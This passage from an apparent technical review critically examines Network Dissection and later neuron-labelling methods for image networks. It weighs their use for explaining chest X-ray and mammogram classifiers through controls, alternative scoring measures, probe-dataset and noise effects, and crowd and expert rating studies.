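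There are also no counts for a network with random weights or for rotated units. Without them, we can't tell how many of the 65 or 100 detectors any network would have on these images. The ImageNet network before any training on X-rays would be an even more useful baseline. It already has units for edges, textures and bright blobs, and some of these would surely overlap with ribs, tubes or the heart. If it had 50 detectors, the X-ray training would have added only 15 in one model and 50 in the other.

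Another easy control would be to swap the masks between patients with the same finding. A unit that locates each patient's effusion should score much lower with another patient's mask, while a unit that responds to the lower chest in general would score about the same. This would measure the effect of the shared layout of chest X-rays directly rather than estimating it.

Overlap between the training and probe images is a smaller concern. The pooled model's training data included images from ChestX-ray8, which also supplied the boxes, so the model may have trained on some of the boxed images unless the researchers held them out. It was not trained on the boxes themselves, so it could not have learned to match them. But a network can respond more strongly to images it has memorized, which could push a few units over the cut-off. Models trained only on CheXpert or BrixIA don't have this problem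 with the ChestX-ray8 boxes.

Khakzar and colleagues have made their code public, so other groups could run all these checks. There is no known replication of the counts.

### Semantic attribution

The number of detectors describes a model as a whole. For doctors who want to know about a single patient, Khakzar and colleagues propose semantic attribution, which identifies the unit that mattered most to a prediction. The method has four steps.

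1. The network processes the X-ray, and the method records the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Integrated gradients estimates how much each value in these maps contributed to the prediction.
3. For each unit, the method adds up the magnitudes of the contributions from all positions in its feature map.
4. It takes the unit with the largest sum and looks up the concept that Network Dissection matched to it.

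If aᵢ is one value in the feature maps and F is the network's output for a finding, the contribution of that value is

Cᵢ = aᵢ × ∫ ∂F(ta)/∂aᵢ dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

The integral is the average sensitivity of the output to aᵢ on the way from zero to the actual values. Averaging avoids a problem with ordinary gradients, which measure sensitivity only at the actual values. A prediction close to 100% hardly reacts to small changes, so an ordinary gradient could be near zero even for the unit that caused the prediction.

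In Khakzar and colleagues' example, the top unit is a consolidation detector. Unlike a heat map alone, this explanation includes a medical term, and the unit's feature map shows where on the X-ray it responded. A radiologist can look at that spot and judge whether it shows consolidation.

The method ranks units by contribution because a highly active unit may have almost no influence on the output. In the last layer of DenseNet121, a unit's contribution to z is simply its average activity times its weight. Here are three invented units and their effect on a prediction of pneumonia:

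| Unit's label | Average activity | Weight for pneumonia | Contribution to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomediastinum | 6.0 | 0.1 | +0.60 |
| Consolidation | 1.5 | 0.8 | +1.20 |
| Effusion | 0.9 | −1.5 | −1.35 |

The heart unit is by far the most active, but the consolidation unit adds twice as much to the score, so ranking units by activity would put these two in the wrong order. Activity also isn't comparable between units, because doubling a unit's values and halving its weight doesn't change any prediction.

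The table also shows a weakness in step 3. Adding up magnitudes discards the sign, so the effusion unit ranks first, with 1.35. Semantic attribution would then explain the pneumonia prediction with "effusion", even though that unit made the network less confident of pneumonia. Keeping the sign and listing the units for and against pneumonia separately would avoid this. Applying the method to the probability instead of z would leave the ranking unchanged, because it multiplies all three contributions by the same factor.

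Measuring contributions from zero causes another difficulty. Every patient has a heart, and if the heart unit adds 0.60 to nearly everyone's score, it doesn't help explain why this patient's score is high. It would be better to compare each unit's contribution with its average across many patients. If the average for the consolidation unit were 0.20, 1.00 of its 1.20 would be specific to this patient.

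One well-chosen example can't show how often the method gives a useful answer. If fewer than a tenth of the units have names, and named units were no more likely than others to rank as most important, the top unit would be nameless for more than nine patients in ten. Named units probably rank first more often than that, since several of the concepts are findings that the network has to predict. The share of patients whose top unit has a name is easy to calculate and would be a much better measure of the method's usefulness.

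Even when the top unit has a name, it may account for only a small part of the prediction, just as the scene network used a whole group of units to recognise ski resorts. An explanation of an X-ray prediction could include the top unit's share of the score, or list enough units to cover most of it.

The explanation also depends on units being named correctly. In CheXpert, half of the images labeled positive for consolidation are also labeled positive for pleural effusion, compared with 39% of all images. Both findings look pale and are often low in the chest. A unit that responds to either could still be named "consolidation", because the scoring rule for X-rays ignores patients without consolidation. Semantic attribution would then use the correct unit with the wrong name, which may be worse than no name, because a doctor would have no reason to doubt it.

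The code for *Interpretable Vertebral Fracture Diagnosis*, which extends Network Dissection to three-dimensional scans, links units to predictions differently. It finds units whose activity is highly correlated with a positive prediction. Because the correlation is measured across many patients, this method avoids selecting units like the heart unit, which is active in everyone. But a correlated unit may have a weight close to zero and merely be active alongside another unit that affects the prediction.

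In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues let clinicians ask what-if questions and intervene in a network's decisions. Semantic attribution already provides the numbers for a simple version of this in the last layer of DenseNet121. If z is 1.0 for the patient in the table, the network gives pneumonia a probability of 73%. Without the consolidation unit, z would be −0.2 and the probability 45%. A doctor who sees only the edge of a rib at the highlighted spot would then know how much of the diagnosis to discount.

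## Tests of the overlap score and of the one-unit, one-concept assumption

Semantic attribution can mislead a doctor if the chosen unit has the wrong name or if no single name fits it. Network Dissection can't reveal when no single name fits, because it scores each unit separately and keeps only one concept for it. Researchers have tested the overlap score and the one-unit, one-concept assumption mainly on networks for everyday photographs, which have enough labeled concepts to try alternatives.

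### Several units for one concept

The rotation experiment showed that random mixtures of units match fewer concepts than single units do, but a well-chosen mixture might still match more. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for such mixtures. For each concept, they learned a weight for every unit in a layer and combined the units' active regions:

M(x) = σ(Σ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

Here Aₖ(x) is the value of unit k at one position in image x, and Tₖ is its activation threshold, set as in the original method so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5% of positions across the dataset. 1[...] equals 1 where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere, wₖ is the learned weight, and σ is the sigmoid function. The combination assigns the concept to a position if M is above 0.5, which happens when the weighted sum is positive.

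Suppose three units have the weights 2, 1 and −3 for "dog". Where only the first two are active, the sum is 3 and M is 0.95, so the combination marks a dog. Where only the first and third are active, the sum is −1 and M is 0.27, so it doesn't. The third unit might respond to sheep, in which case its negative weight offsets the first unit's false responses to sheep.

Fong and Vedaldi tested this on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with the 682 Broden concepts that have outlines. They learned the weights on some of the images and scored the result on others. They also ran a simpler classification test, which uses a weighted sum of the units' average values to predict whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. For each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, the table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

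| Layer | Outlining the concept | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Combining units multiplied the average outlining score by two to four in networks trained with labels, and by five or six in self-supervised networks. Zhou and colleagues had found few object detectors in self-supervised networks when they counted single units. These gains suggest that some of the missing concepts were there but spread over several units.

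Part of the gain in outlining arises because a single unit can mark only 0.5% of all positions, while a combination of many units can mark far more. The eleven colours in Broden together cover nearly every pixel, so an average colour covers about 9% of the area, and even a perfect single-unit detector for it could score only about 0.055. This limit helps explain why combinations beat single units by up to four times on some colours, and why colours needed 128 units to reach their best score. Objects needed 16, and parts and materials 8.

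Classification doesn't have this problem, because it uses the units' average values and no threshold. In classification, combinations still matched or beat single units for 88.1% of concepts in the last layer. So the main conclusion, that most concepts are spread over more than one unit, holds.

Combinations of units did worse than single units mostly on concepts that had few training images or took up little of the image. In outlining, the failures were either concepts with only 10 to 100 training images, where the weights overfitted those images, or objects that covered less than 1% of the image on average. In classification, 103 of the 133 failures in the last layer were for concepts that appeared in at most 20 training images.

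These failure cases are typical of chest X-rays, where the findings have few marked examples and nodules are tiny. The last layer of DenseNet121 also has four times as many units as AlexNet's, so each combination has four times as many weights to learn. Applying Net2Vec to these data would probably require limiting each combination to a handful of units.

Fong and Vedaldi also scored images one by one, and found that the best single unit for "dog" or "train" scored exactly zero on many images that contained one, usually because no part of the feature map passed the activation threshold. A missed dog still adds its area to the union and lowers the pooled IoU, so their statement that the pooled IoU ignores such images isn't quite right. But a unit that traces half of the dogs well can get the same pooled score as one that traces all of them badly.

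The threshold makes many of these zeros unavoidable. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 13 by 13 cells, so an average unit has less than one active cell per image. Readers don't see this in the published pictures of units, which show only the images with the strongest responses. Fong and Vedaldi suggest choosing examples from every tenth of the range of scores instead. When they did this for "dog" and "airplane", the combinations gave sensible outlines for most examples, but the single units gave them only near the top of the range.

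Their results also partly support interpreting single units. Units with a higher IoU for a concept tend to have a larger weight in the combination for that concept, with negative weights counted as zero. This correlation was statistically significant for 82% of concepts in the last layer and 47% in the first. The support is weaker than these percentages suggest, because with 256 units a correlation of only 0.16 is significant at the level they used. Still, a high single-unit score usually means that the unit helps represent the concept, though perhaps not alone.

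### Several concepts for one unit

The converse problem is a unit that responds to more than one thing. Fong and Vedaldi found a unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. They also found that many units were the best match for several concepts. Some of this sharing is unavoidable, since 682 concepts can't each have their own unit in a layer of 256. The X-ray network has far more units than marked concepts, so those concepts don't have to share units. Its units may still combine a marked concept with something that nobody marked.

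Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the IoU but replaced the single concept with a logical formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The formula's mask is computed from the masks of its concepts, so the mask for "water OR river" contains every pixel marked as either. Mu and Andreas applied this method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places365, with 1,105 concepts from ADE20k, one of the collections in Broden.

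There are billions of possible formulas with three concepts, too many to score, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which extends only the highest-scoring formulas. It first scores every single concept, as Network Dissection does, and keeps the best ten. It then joins each of these with every concept in every permitted way, scores the results and again keeps the best ten. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a chosen length.

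One of their units, number 483, got the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". With invented areas, and 100 units of area active in total, the search might go like this:

| Formula | Marked area | Shared with the unit | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 300 | 60 | 340 | 0.18 |
| water OR river | 400 | 85 | 415 | 0.20 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 200 | 80 | 220 | 0.36 |

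Adding "river" covers more of what the unit responds to. Excluding blue pixels then halves the marked area but barely reduces the shared area, because this unit rarely responds to blue water. The search can miss a good formula if its parts score badly on their own, because it drops them early.

The average best IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some single-concept names were badly misleading. Network Dissection labels unit 106 a "bullring" detector, with an IoU of 0.05, but a ten-concept formula that includes pitches, courts and baseball fields scores 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, though not to football fields.

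Mu and Andreas then read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful units had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images for this unit all show vertical rails, which connect the seemingly unrelated terms but are not a concept in Broden.

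Formulas also separated units that had shared a name. With single concepts, 15 units were named "pool table" and 12 "house", and only 42% of the names belonged to a single unit, compared with 97% with three concepts. This would be useful for the X-ray models, where many of the detectors must share names. Covid-CXR includes outlines of both consolidation and the left lung, so formulas could show whether two "consolidation" units respond to different sides of the chest.

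A longer formula has more chances to fit, and La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that extra length can raise the IoU artificially. The risk is greater with few images. Even 19 concepts allow about 62,000 formulas of length three, and some of them would fit the 32 consolidation images by chance. Researchers would therefore need to score the winning formula on images that the search hadn't used. The NOT operator is also unreliable on ChestX-ray8, because a patient whose image has no effusion box may still have an effusion.

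Units that match concepts more closely also don't necessarily make a network more accurate. Mu and Andreas found that the scene network's accuracy was somewhat higher on images where well-explained units were active (a correlation of 0.31 across units). In a language network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. Its best-explained units relied on crude cues, such as the word "nobody" in the second sentence, which made the network predict a contradiction. Similarly, an X-ray unit that matches tubes almost perfectly could be a sign that the model relies on shortcuts.

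The formulas predicted some of the scene network's mistakes. Unit 483 contributes to the prediction "swimming hole". When the researchers coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, several networks changed their answer to "grotto". Hand-picked examples like this can't show how often a formula is right, but they test a unit's role more directly than overlap alone does.

### Names that change with the level of activity

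So far, "active" has meant the top 0.5% of a unit's values. La Rosa and colleagues instead divided all of a unit's nonzero values into five ranges with k-means, which groups nearby values, and searched for the best three-concept formula in each range. To reduce the computation, they first estimated the highest score each formula could reach and skipped those that could not have the best score. For a single range, this cut the number of formulas scored in full from about 40,000 per unit to 129 on average.

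In the same kind of ResNet, the formulas changed from range to range. One unit responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings as its activity rose. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Over all five ranges, the researchers judged about 85% of units to be polysemantic, though they caution that such judgements are subjective. Mu and Andreas had found 31% at the highest activations.

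In the lowest activation ranges, the formulas meant very little. Most were lists of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same formulas appeared for many units. The search also returned them for untrained networks, so they are what it produces when there is nothing to find. The researchers call these ranges unspecialised.

| Range of activity | Average IoU | Share of units with an unspecialised range |
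|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The meaningless formulas have the highest scores, three times those at the top of the activation range, because large regions overlap by chance. If a range covered a third of the image area and the three colours covered half, chance would give an IoU of 0.25. A cut-off of 0.04 is therefore meaningful only at the activation threshold researchers chose it for, and a method that picked the range with the highest IoU would pick one whose formulas are meaningless.

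This is a good argument for looking at high values first, as Network Dissection does, but those values account for little of what a unit does in the network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) disabled the units of a 50-layer ResNet one at a time and recorded the effect on the network's accuracy and loss for each ImageNet validation image. The 0.2% of images that activated a unit most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

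These figures add up the size of every effect, whether it helped or harmed the prediction, so many tiny effects can outweigh a few decisive ones. Strong responses also mattered more per image, with about seven times the average effect. Even so, a description based only on strong responses leaves out most of the unit's influence.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. For one unit, the description begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To predict the unit's activity in a new image, they multiply each weight by the probability that the image shows the concept, then add the results. An image with a ski probability of 0.9, a sled probability of 0.1 and a snowmobile probability of 0 would get 2.34 + 0.20 = 2.54 from these three terms. The unit also responds more weakly to dog-like animals, which would not be apparent from the images that activate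 it most.

To find the weights, they fit a linear model that penalises the use of many concepts, then add promising concepts one at a time, up to ten, as long as the predictions keep improving. The probabilities come from existing labels or from a model that compares images with text. They test the description on images not used in the fitting. This is stricter than measuring overlap at the unit's highest activations, because the description must also predict weak and moderate responses. But the test uses the unit's average activation over the whole image, so it doesn't compare locations, as Network Dissection was designed to do.

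The finding is a serious problem for semantic attribution on X-rays. With 7-by-7 feature maps, a unit has no cell above its threshold in most X-rays. For most patients, its whole contribution to the diagnosis therefore comes from lower values, which its name does not describe. A "consolidation" unit could be the top unit for a patient even if it responds only moderately, perhaps to something else. Khakzar and colleagues could reduce the risk by showing the name only when the unit is above its threshold in that patient's X-ray.

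### Deleting and adding labels

The studies above question what the score is applied to, but the score might also be a poor way to choose between labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 measures, including IoU, that researchers have used or could use to judge a unit's label. Their opening example uses a probe dataset of six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" unit is active for the first three.

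| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall here is the share of the unit's active images that have the label, and precision is the share of labelled images in which the unit is active. (Some researchers use these two words the other way round.) For a unit that detects pets, the label "animal" is too broad but has the same recall as "pet", while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have the same precision as "pet". IoU is the only one of the three measures that scores "pet" above all the other labels.

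Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. The first deletes half of a correct concept's labels at random, and the second adds the label to random images until twice as many have it. Either change makes the labels worse, so a good measure should give them a lower score. In the example, deleting the cat's "pet" label leaves only the two dogs labeled, which matches the row for "dog". Doubling the "pet" labels from three to six matches the row for "animal".

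The tests covered eight sets of units from vision and language models, and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also covered simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if it reacted in more than 90% of cases in every test.

| Measure | Reacts to deleted labels | Reacts to added labels | Score on units with a known role |
|---|---|---|---|
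| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |

Five measures passed, including IoU and correlation. Most of the measures that failed worked poorly for rare concepts. If 20 images out of 10,000 show a concept and a unit detects it perfectly, deleting 10 of the 20 labels lowers accuracy by only 0.001, because the unit still matches the labels on the other 9,990 images. IoU excludes images where neither the unit nor the labels mark the concept as present, so it falls from 1 to 0.5.

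The last column comes from a different test, which uses units whose role is already known, such as the output unit for one bird species. A measure should give each of these units a higher score with its correct label than any unit gets with a wrong one. A value of 1 would mean that it always does. IoU did clearly worse than correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because IoU reduces a unit's values to active or inactive, which discards information, and because no single threshold suits every unit.

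Correlation would also have an advantage on X-rays. It compares a unit's full range of values with the mask, so a good lung detector wouldn't fail just because the lung covers more area than the unit is allowed to mark. This is a reason to try correlation on X-rays, but not evidence that it works there. The image datasets in these tests have whole-image labels, so they provide little evidence of how well either measure handles outlines, let alone loose boxes.

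Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. A measure that passes can distinguish the right label from a randomly halved or doubled version of it, but it can't identify the right label if it isn't on the list.

### The X-ray version of the score

The IoU that passed testing sums over the whole probe dataset, including images without the concept. The X-ray version sums only over images that contain the concept, so that result doesn't apply to it.

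Suppose that 100 X-rays each have a box for effusion. In each one, the same unit marks 4% of the area, the box covers 10%, and the two overlap on 3%, so together they cover 11%. The unit is inactive in all other images. Someone then deletes the boxes from 50 of the X-rays.

| Boxes and version | Shared area, in % of one image | Combined area, in % of one image | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 boxes, either version | 300 | 1,100 | 0.27 |
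| 50 boxes, original version | 150 | 750 | 0.20 |
| 50 boxes, X-ray version | 150 | 550 | 0.27 |

In the original version, the 50 images without boxes stay in the sums as long as they have some other label in the same category. The unit's active area in them counts as an error, so the score falls. In the X-ray version, those images are left out of the sums. The shared and combined areas both halve, so the score stays the same. With real images, the score would move slightly up or down, depending on which half kept its boxes.

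The "pets" example gives the same result. If each label covers the whole image and the sums include only images with that label, "dog", "cat" and "pet" all score 1, while "animal" scores 0.5. For such labels, the X-ray version of the score is identical to precision, which responded to deleted labels for fewer than half of the units. The score can still be used to reject a label that is too broad, but not one that is too narrow.

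If a unit responds to any pale area in the lungs, the labels "effusion", "infiltration" and "pneumonia" are all too narrow for it, but the X-ray version can't lower their scores for that. The unit's name may then depend on the size of the boxes. A unit that marks the same small area inside every box scores highest for effusion because the boxes around effusions are smaller. It would therefore be named an "effusion" detector even if it were equally good at detecting all three.

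Khakzar and colleagues had a reason to leave out the other images, since many of them may show findings that nobody boxed. A compromise would be to add X-rays that show other diseases but that a radiologist has checked and found free of the finding. Their masks for the finding would be empty, so nobody would have to draw them, and activity in those images would correctly count as an error.

### Different probe images

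A unit's name also depends on the pictures in the probe dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, dissected the same 18-layer ResNet twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, another of the collections in Broden. Of 123 units that passed the cut-off on both, 60 (49%) had very different names according to the main text, or 69 (56%) according to the appendix.

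| Unit | Name and IoU with ADE20k | Name and IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant, 0.082 | potted plant, 0.194 |
| 318 | computer, 0.079 | TV, 0.251 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | TV, 0.086 |

The first two changes are harmless, but the others aren't. At least one of those is not a borderline case, since unit 446 has a high score for "pool table" by the standards of this method. The image collections differ in content. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom images often show a person or an animal asleep on the bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

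Perhaps these units respond to both concepts, and each collection reveals one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 units passed the cut-off for both. But the check is too strict. If a unit responds to horses and pool tables, and the images contain many pool tables and few horses, nearly all of its activity counts as an error for "horse", so its IoU for "horse" will be low even if it responds to every horse. More than 7 of the units may well be polysemantic.

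They advise choosing probe images that resemble the training images, and they suggest a way to measure the resemblance. They retrained only the network's last layer, on probe images, to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched those predictions 75.7% of the time for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal, so even the ADE20k images differ noticeably from the Places365 images that the original network learned from.

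The same concern applies to the X-ray models. The masks for consolidation all come from Covid-CXR and the boxes for cardiomegaly all from ChestX-ray8, so a unit that responds more strongly to the look of one collection is more likely to be named after one of that collection's concepts. Repeating the comparison would require two collections that mark the same findings, such as ChestX-ray8 and VinDr-CXR, which both have boxes for cardiomegaly and effusion. If half of the names changed, as they did for scenes, a hospital couldn't assume that the published names apply to its own images.

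Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether the concepts are simple enough to explain anything. They trained linear classifiers on the features of an ImageNet network and found that most Broden concepts were harder to learn than the scenes they are supposed to explain. Five concepts used in an explanation of "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were all harder to learn than "bathroom". A network is unlikely to recognise a bathroom by first recognising a shower if showers are harder to learn. However, concepts with few examples will look hard for that reason alone, so this comparison probably overstates the problem.

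### Noise in the images

Small changes to the same images can change the names too. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to Broden and repeated the dissection of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. The figure in the abstract, that weak noise changes the descriptions of up to 28% of units, is for MILAN, a method that writes a short description of each unit. Network Dissection was much more stable. On pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changed about 6% of the names in the last convolutional layer, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is still hard to see, changed 17.6%.

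Fewer names changed in earlier layers. At the higher noise level, 6% changed in the fourth group of layers and less than 1% in the third. The number of changes also depended on the kind of noise. At the same level, noise that raises or lowers each pixel's value by the same fixed amount changed 42% of the names in the last layer.

These counts weight all changes equally, so a unit that switches from "house" to "building" counts as much as one that switches from "bus" to "bed". Two concepts with nearly equal scores can also easily swap places. The study tracks the units' names, not the number of detectors, so it doesn't show how much noise would affect a comparison such as 65 detectors against 100.

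Deliberate changes were far more effective. Srivastava and colleagues adjusted images so that a unit became less active on its own concept and more active on another. They changed 96% of the names they targeted in the last layer by altering fewer than 10% of the images, by at most 4/255 of the brightness range per pixel. They turned one "bus" unit into a "bed" unit, with an IoU of 0.17, by altering 2,532 of 63,296 images. Names for objects, parts, scenes and materials were easy to change, but names for colours and textures were harder.

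They have in mind an auditor who checks a model for bias with images that the developer supplied. The attack is a real threat there, and auditors can avoid it by using their own images. It is a weaker argument against the overlap score, because tiny, carefully chosen changes can alter almost anything an image network computes, and the altered unit really does respond to the beds in the altered pictures. Random noise is a more relevant test for hospitals, because noise in X-rays varies with the dose and the equipment, and a radiologist can't use a name that disappears when the image is slightly grainier.

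## How people judge the labels given to units

Bau and colleagues define interpretability as alignment with human concepts, so an obvious test of a unit's label is to ask people whether it fits. Crowd workers have done this for networks trained on photographs. For networks trained on mammograms and CT scans, medical experts have supplied the labels themselves.

### Crowd workers on AlexNet

In 2017, Bau and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to test their automatic labels for the units of an AlexNet trained on Places205. They compared the labels with phrases that people had written for the same units, using a method from 2014 work by Zhou and colleagues. Workers saw the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, described the common theme in their own words, and marked the images that didn't fit. To catch careless answers, the researchers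 added three images that clearly didn't belong, and workers couldn't submit the task without marking them.

The longer account by Zhou and colleagues describes how the comparison worked:

1. Three workers had described each unit. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one its writer was most confident about if the workers disagreed.
2. Raters checked whether this phrase was valid. If they accepted it, the researchers counted the unit as interpretable, and otherwise they left it out.
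3. For each interpretable unit, raters saw 15 of its strongest images with the active regions highlighted, along with either the human phrase or the Network Dissection label. They voted on whether the words described most of the highlighted regions, without knowing where the words came from.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
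|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The human phrases had an advantage because step 2 removed every unit whose human phrase the raters rejected. The 91% at conv5 therefore mostly measures how often people accept the same phrase a second time. Nobody screened the automatic labels this way, so the 20-point gap probably overstates how much better people are at naming units.

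The restriction to interpretable units also means that the 71% doesn't describe the whole layer. It corresponds to 138 of the layer's 256 units, or 54%. The 62 units excluded by the restriction have automatic labels too, but nobody rated those labels.

Many of the rated labels probably came from units that Network Dissection wouldn't count as detectors. If the rated network was similar to the AlexNet on MIT CSAIL's results page, which has 102 detectors in this layer, at least 92 of the 194 labels were below the IoU cut-off. Raters may therefore have accepted more than 71% of the detectors' labels. The researchers could have tested the score most directly by checking whether labels with a higher IoU got more "yes" votes, but they don't report this.

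The results at conv5 also differ by type of label:

| Type | Units | Human phrases judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |

People accepted texture labels least often (9 of 23), and the share accepted at conv1 was 26%. Broden's vocabulary is part of the reason, since Bau and colleagues say that its colours and textures match only a minority of conv1 units well. But some of the disagreement is harmless. Network Dissection labelled one conv4 unit "chequered" where people had written "windows", and both words suit a grid of panes.

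People accept texture labels less often than any other type, and textures account for nearly a third of the unique detectors counted on the MIT CSAIL page.

### Ratings beyond the strongest images

According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common way to evaluate a unit's label is to show people the images that activate the unit most strongly, although this can't reveal that a label is too general.

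Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tried a stricter test. Raters marked which images showed the concept named in a unit's label, and the researchers correlated their answers with the unit's activity. Doing this for every image in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 per label. The researchers therefore chose images that were likely to affect the result, based on the unit's activity and a model's estimate of whether each image showed the concept, and then corrected for the uneven sampling. With 90 images and two raters, the cost fell to 72 cents per label.

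Careless answers are a serious problem for rare concepts. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, so if a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, one person rating them all would give about 6,500 false "yes" answers and only about 44 correct ones. The researchers allowed for this with Bayes' rule. If a concept has a 1% chance of being in an image, one "yes" raises the chance to 6% and two raise it to 31%.

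Network Dissection did too poorly in an automated first round to be included in the human study. Its average correlation was 0.12 for a ResNet-50 and 0.03 for a transformer, both trained on ImageNet, while the best method that assigns one concept per unit reached 0.24 and 0.30. The researchers blame the vocabulary, since Broden lacks many of the animal species that ImageNet networks learn, and they think the method might do better on networks trained on Places365. The result is weak evidence against the overlap score itself, but it is more worrying for chest X-rays, where the vocabulary is far smaller.

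The stricter test can also change which method looks best, because a description can fit a unit's strongest images very well but the rest poorly. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presented a method that writes a free-form description from a unit's strongest images. People chose its description as the best more than twice as often as the strongest competitor's. One competitor was *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which uses a model trained on images and text to pick a label from a list of words. But when Oikarinen and colleagues had raters judge a wider range of images, CLIP-Dissect scored higher, with an average correlation of 0.16 against 0.12 for the newer method. They had replaced the language model in the newer method, so the comparison isn't exact.

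### Experts on mammography networks

Crowd workers can recognise everyday objects such as lamps, but few could recognise a malignant calcification, so Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, asked two breast radiologists and a medical physicist to name the units. The researchers kept Network Dissection's method of highlighting a unit's active regions but replaced the automatic matching with expert judgement.

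The researchers trained four networks to tell whether a patch of a mammogram showed cancer. Each survey listed 40 to 50 units, usually from a network's last convolutional layer. The researchers chose some units because most of the patches that activated them most strongly contained cancer, and picked others at random. For each unit, the experts first saw several patches with the active regions highlighted, and could then open a page with more patches and the whole mammogram. They recorded on a form whether the images showed a recognisable phenomenon, what it was and how it related to breast cancer.

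The researchers compared the labels of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting breast images. Many labels matched its terms, although the network had been trained only on whether cancer was present. Some units had no clear connection with breast cancer, and others mixed several phenomena, such as masses and calcifications (calcium deposits). The paper doesn't give the number of units in each group. The experts were among its authors, so they knew what the team hoped to find.

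A unit with no apparent connection to cancer may still be useful. In another version of the paper, Wu and colleagues planned to check whether such units respond to signs of cancer that doctors don't currently use. An automatic search through existing terms could not find such a sign.

In *DeepMiner*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018) used the expert labels to explain a classifier's decisions. They trained a ResNet-152 to classify patches as normal, benign or malignant, then selected units by their influence on its decisions. A unit's influence on a class is its highest activity in the image multiplied by its weight for that class. For each class, they took the 20 units that were most often influential, which gave 60 of the layer's 2,048 units. Across images, these units made up 59% of the eight most influential units for normal tissue, 70% for benign findings and 76% for malignant ones.

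A radiologist and a medical physicist examined dozens of patches for each unit, and at least one of them gave a medical name to 45 of the 60 units. This standard is generous, because if each expert had named a random half of the units, an average of 45 units would still have received at least one name. The paper doesn't report how often the two experts agreed on a name, which would be better evidence that the names are meaningful.

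The following labels come from the two mammography studies:

| BI-RADS category | Expert's label | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Mass (margin) | Masses with spiculated (spiky) edge | Expert identification |
| Breast composition | Fatty breast texture | Expert identification |
| Associated features | Architectural distortion | Expert identification |
| None | Pectoralis muscle | Expert identification |
| Mass, associated features | Edge of a mass with circumscribed margins | DeepMiner |
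| Calcification | Malignant pleomorphic (irregularly shaped) calcifications | DeepMiner |
| Calcification | Benign vascular calcifications | DeepMiner |

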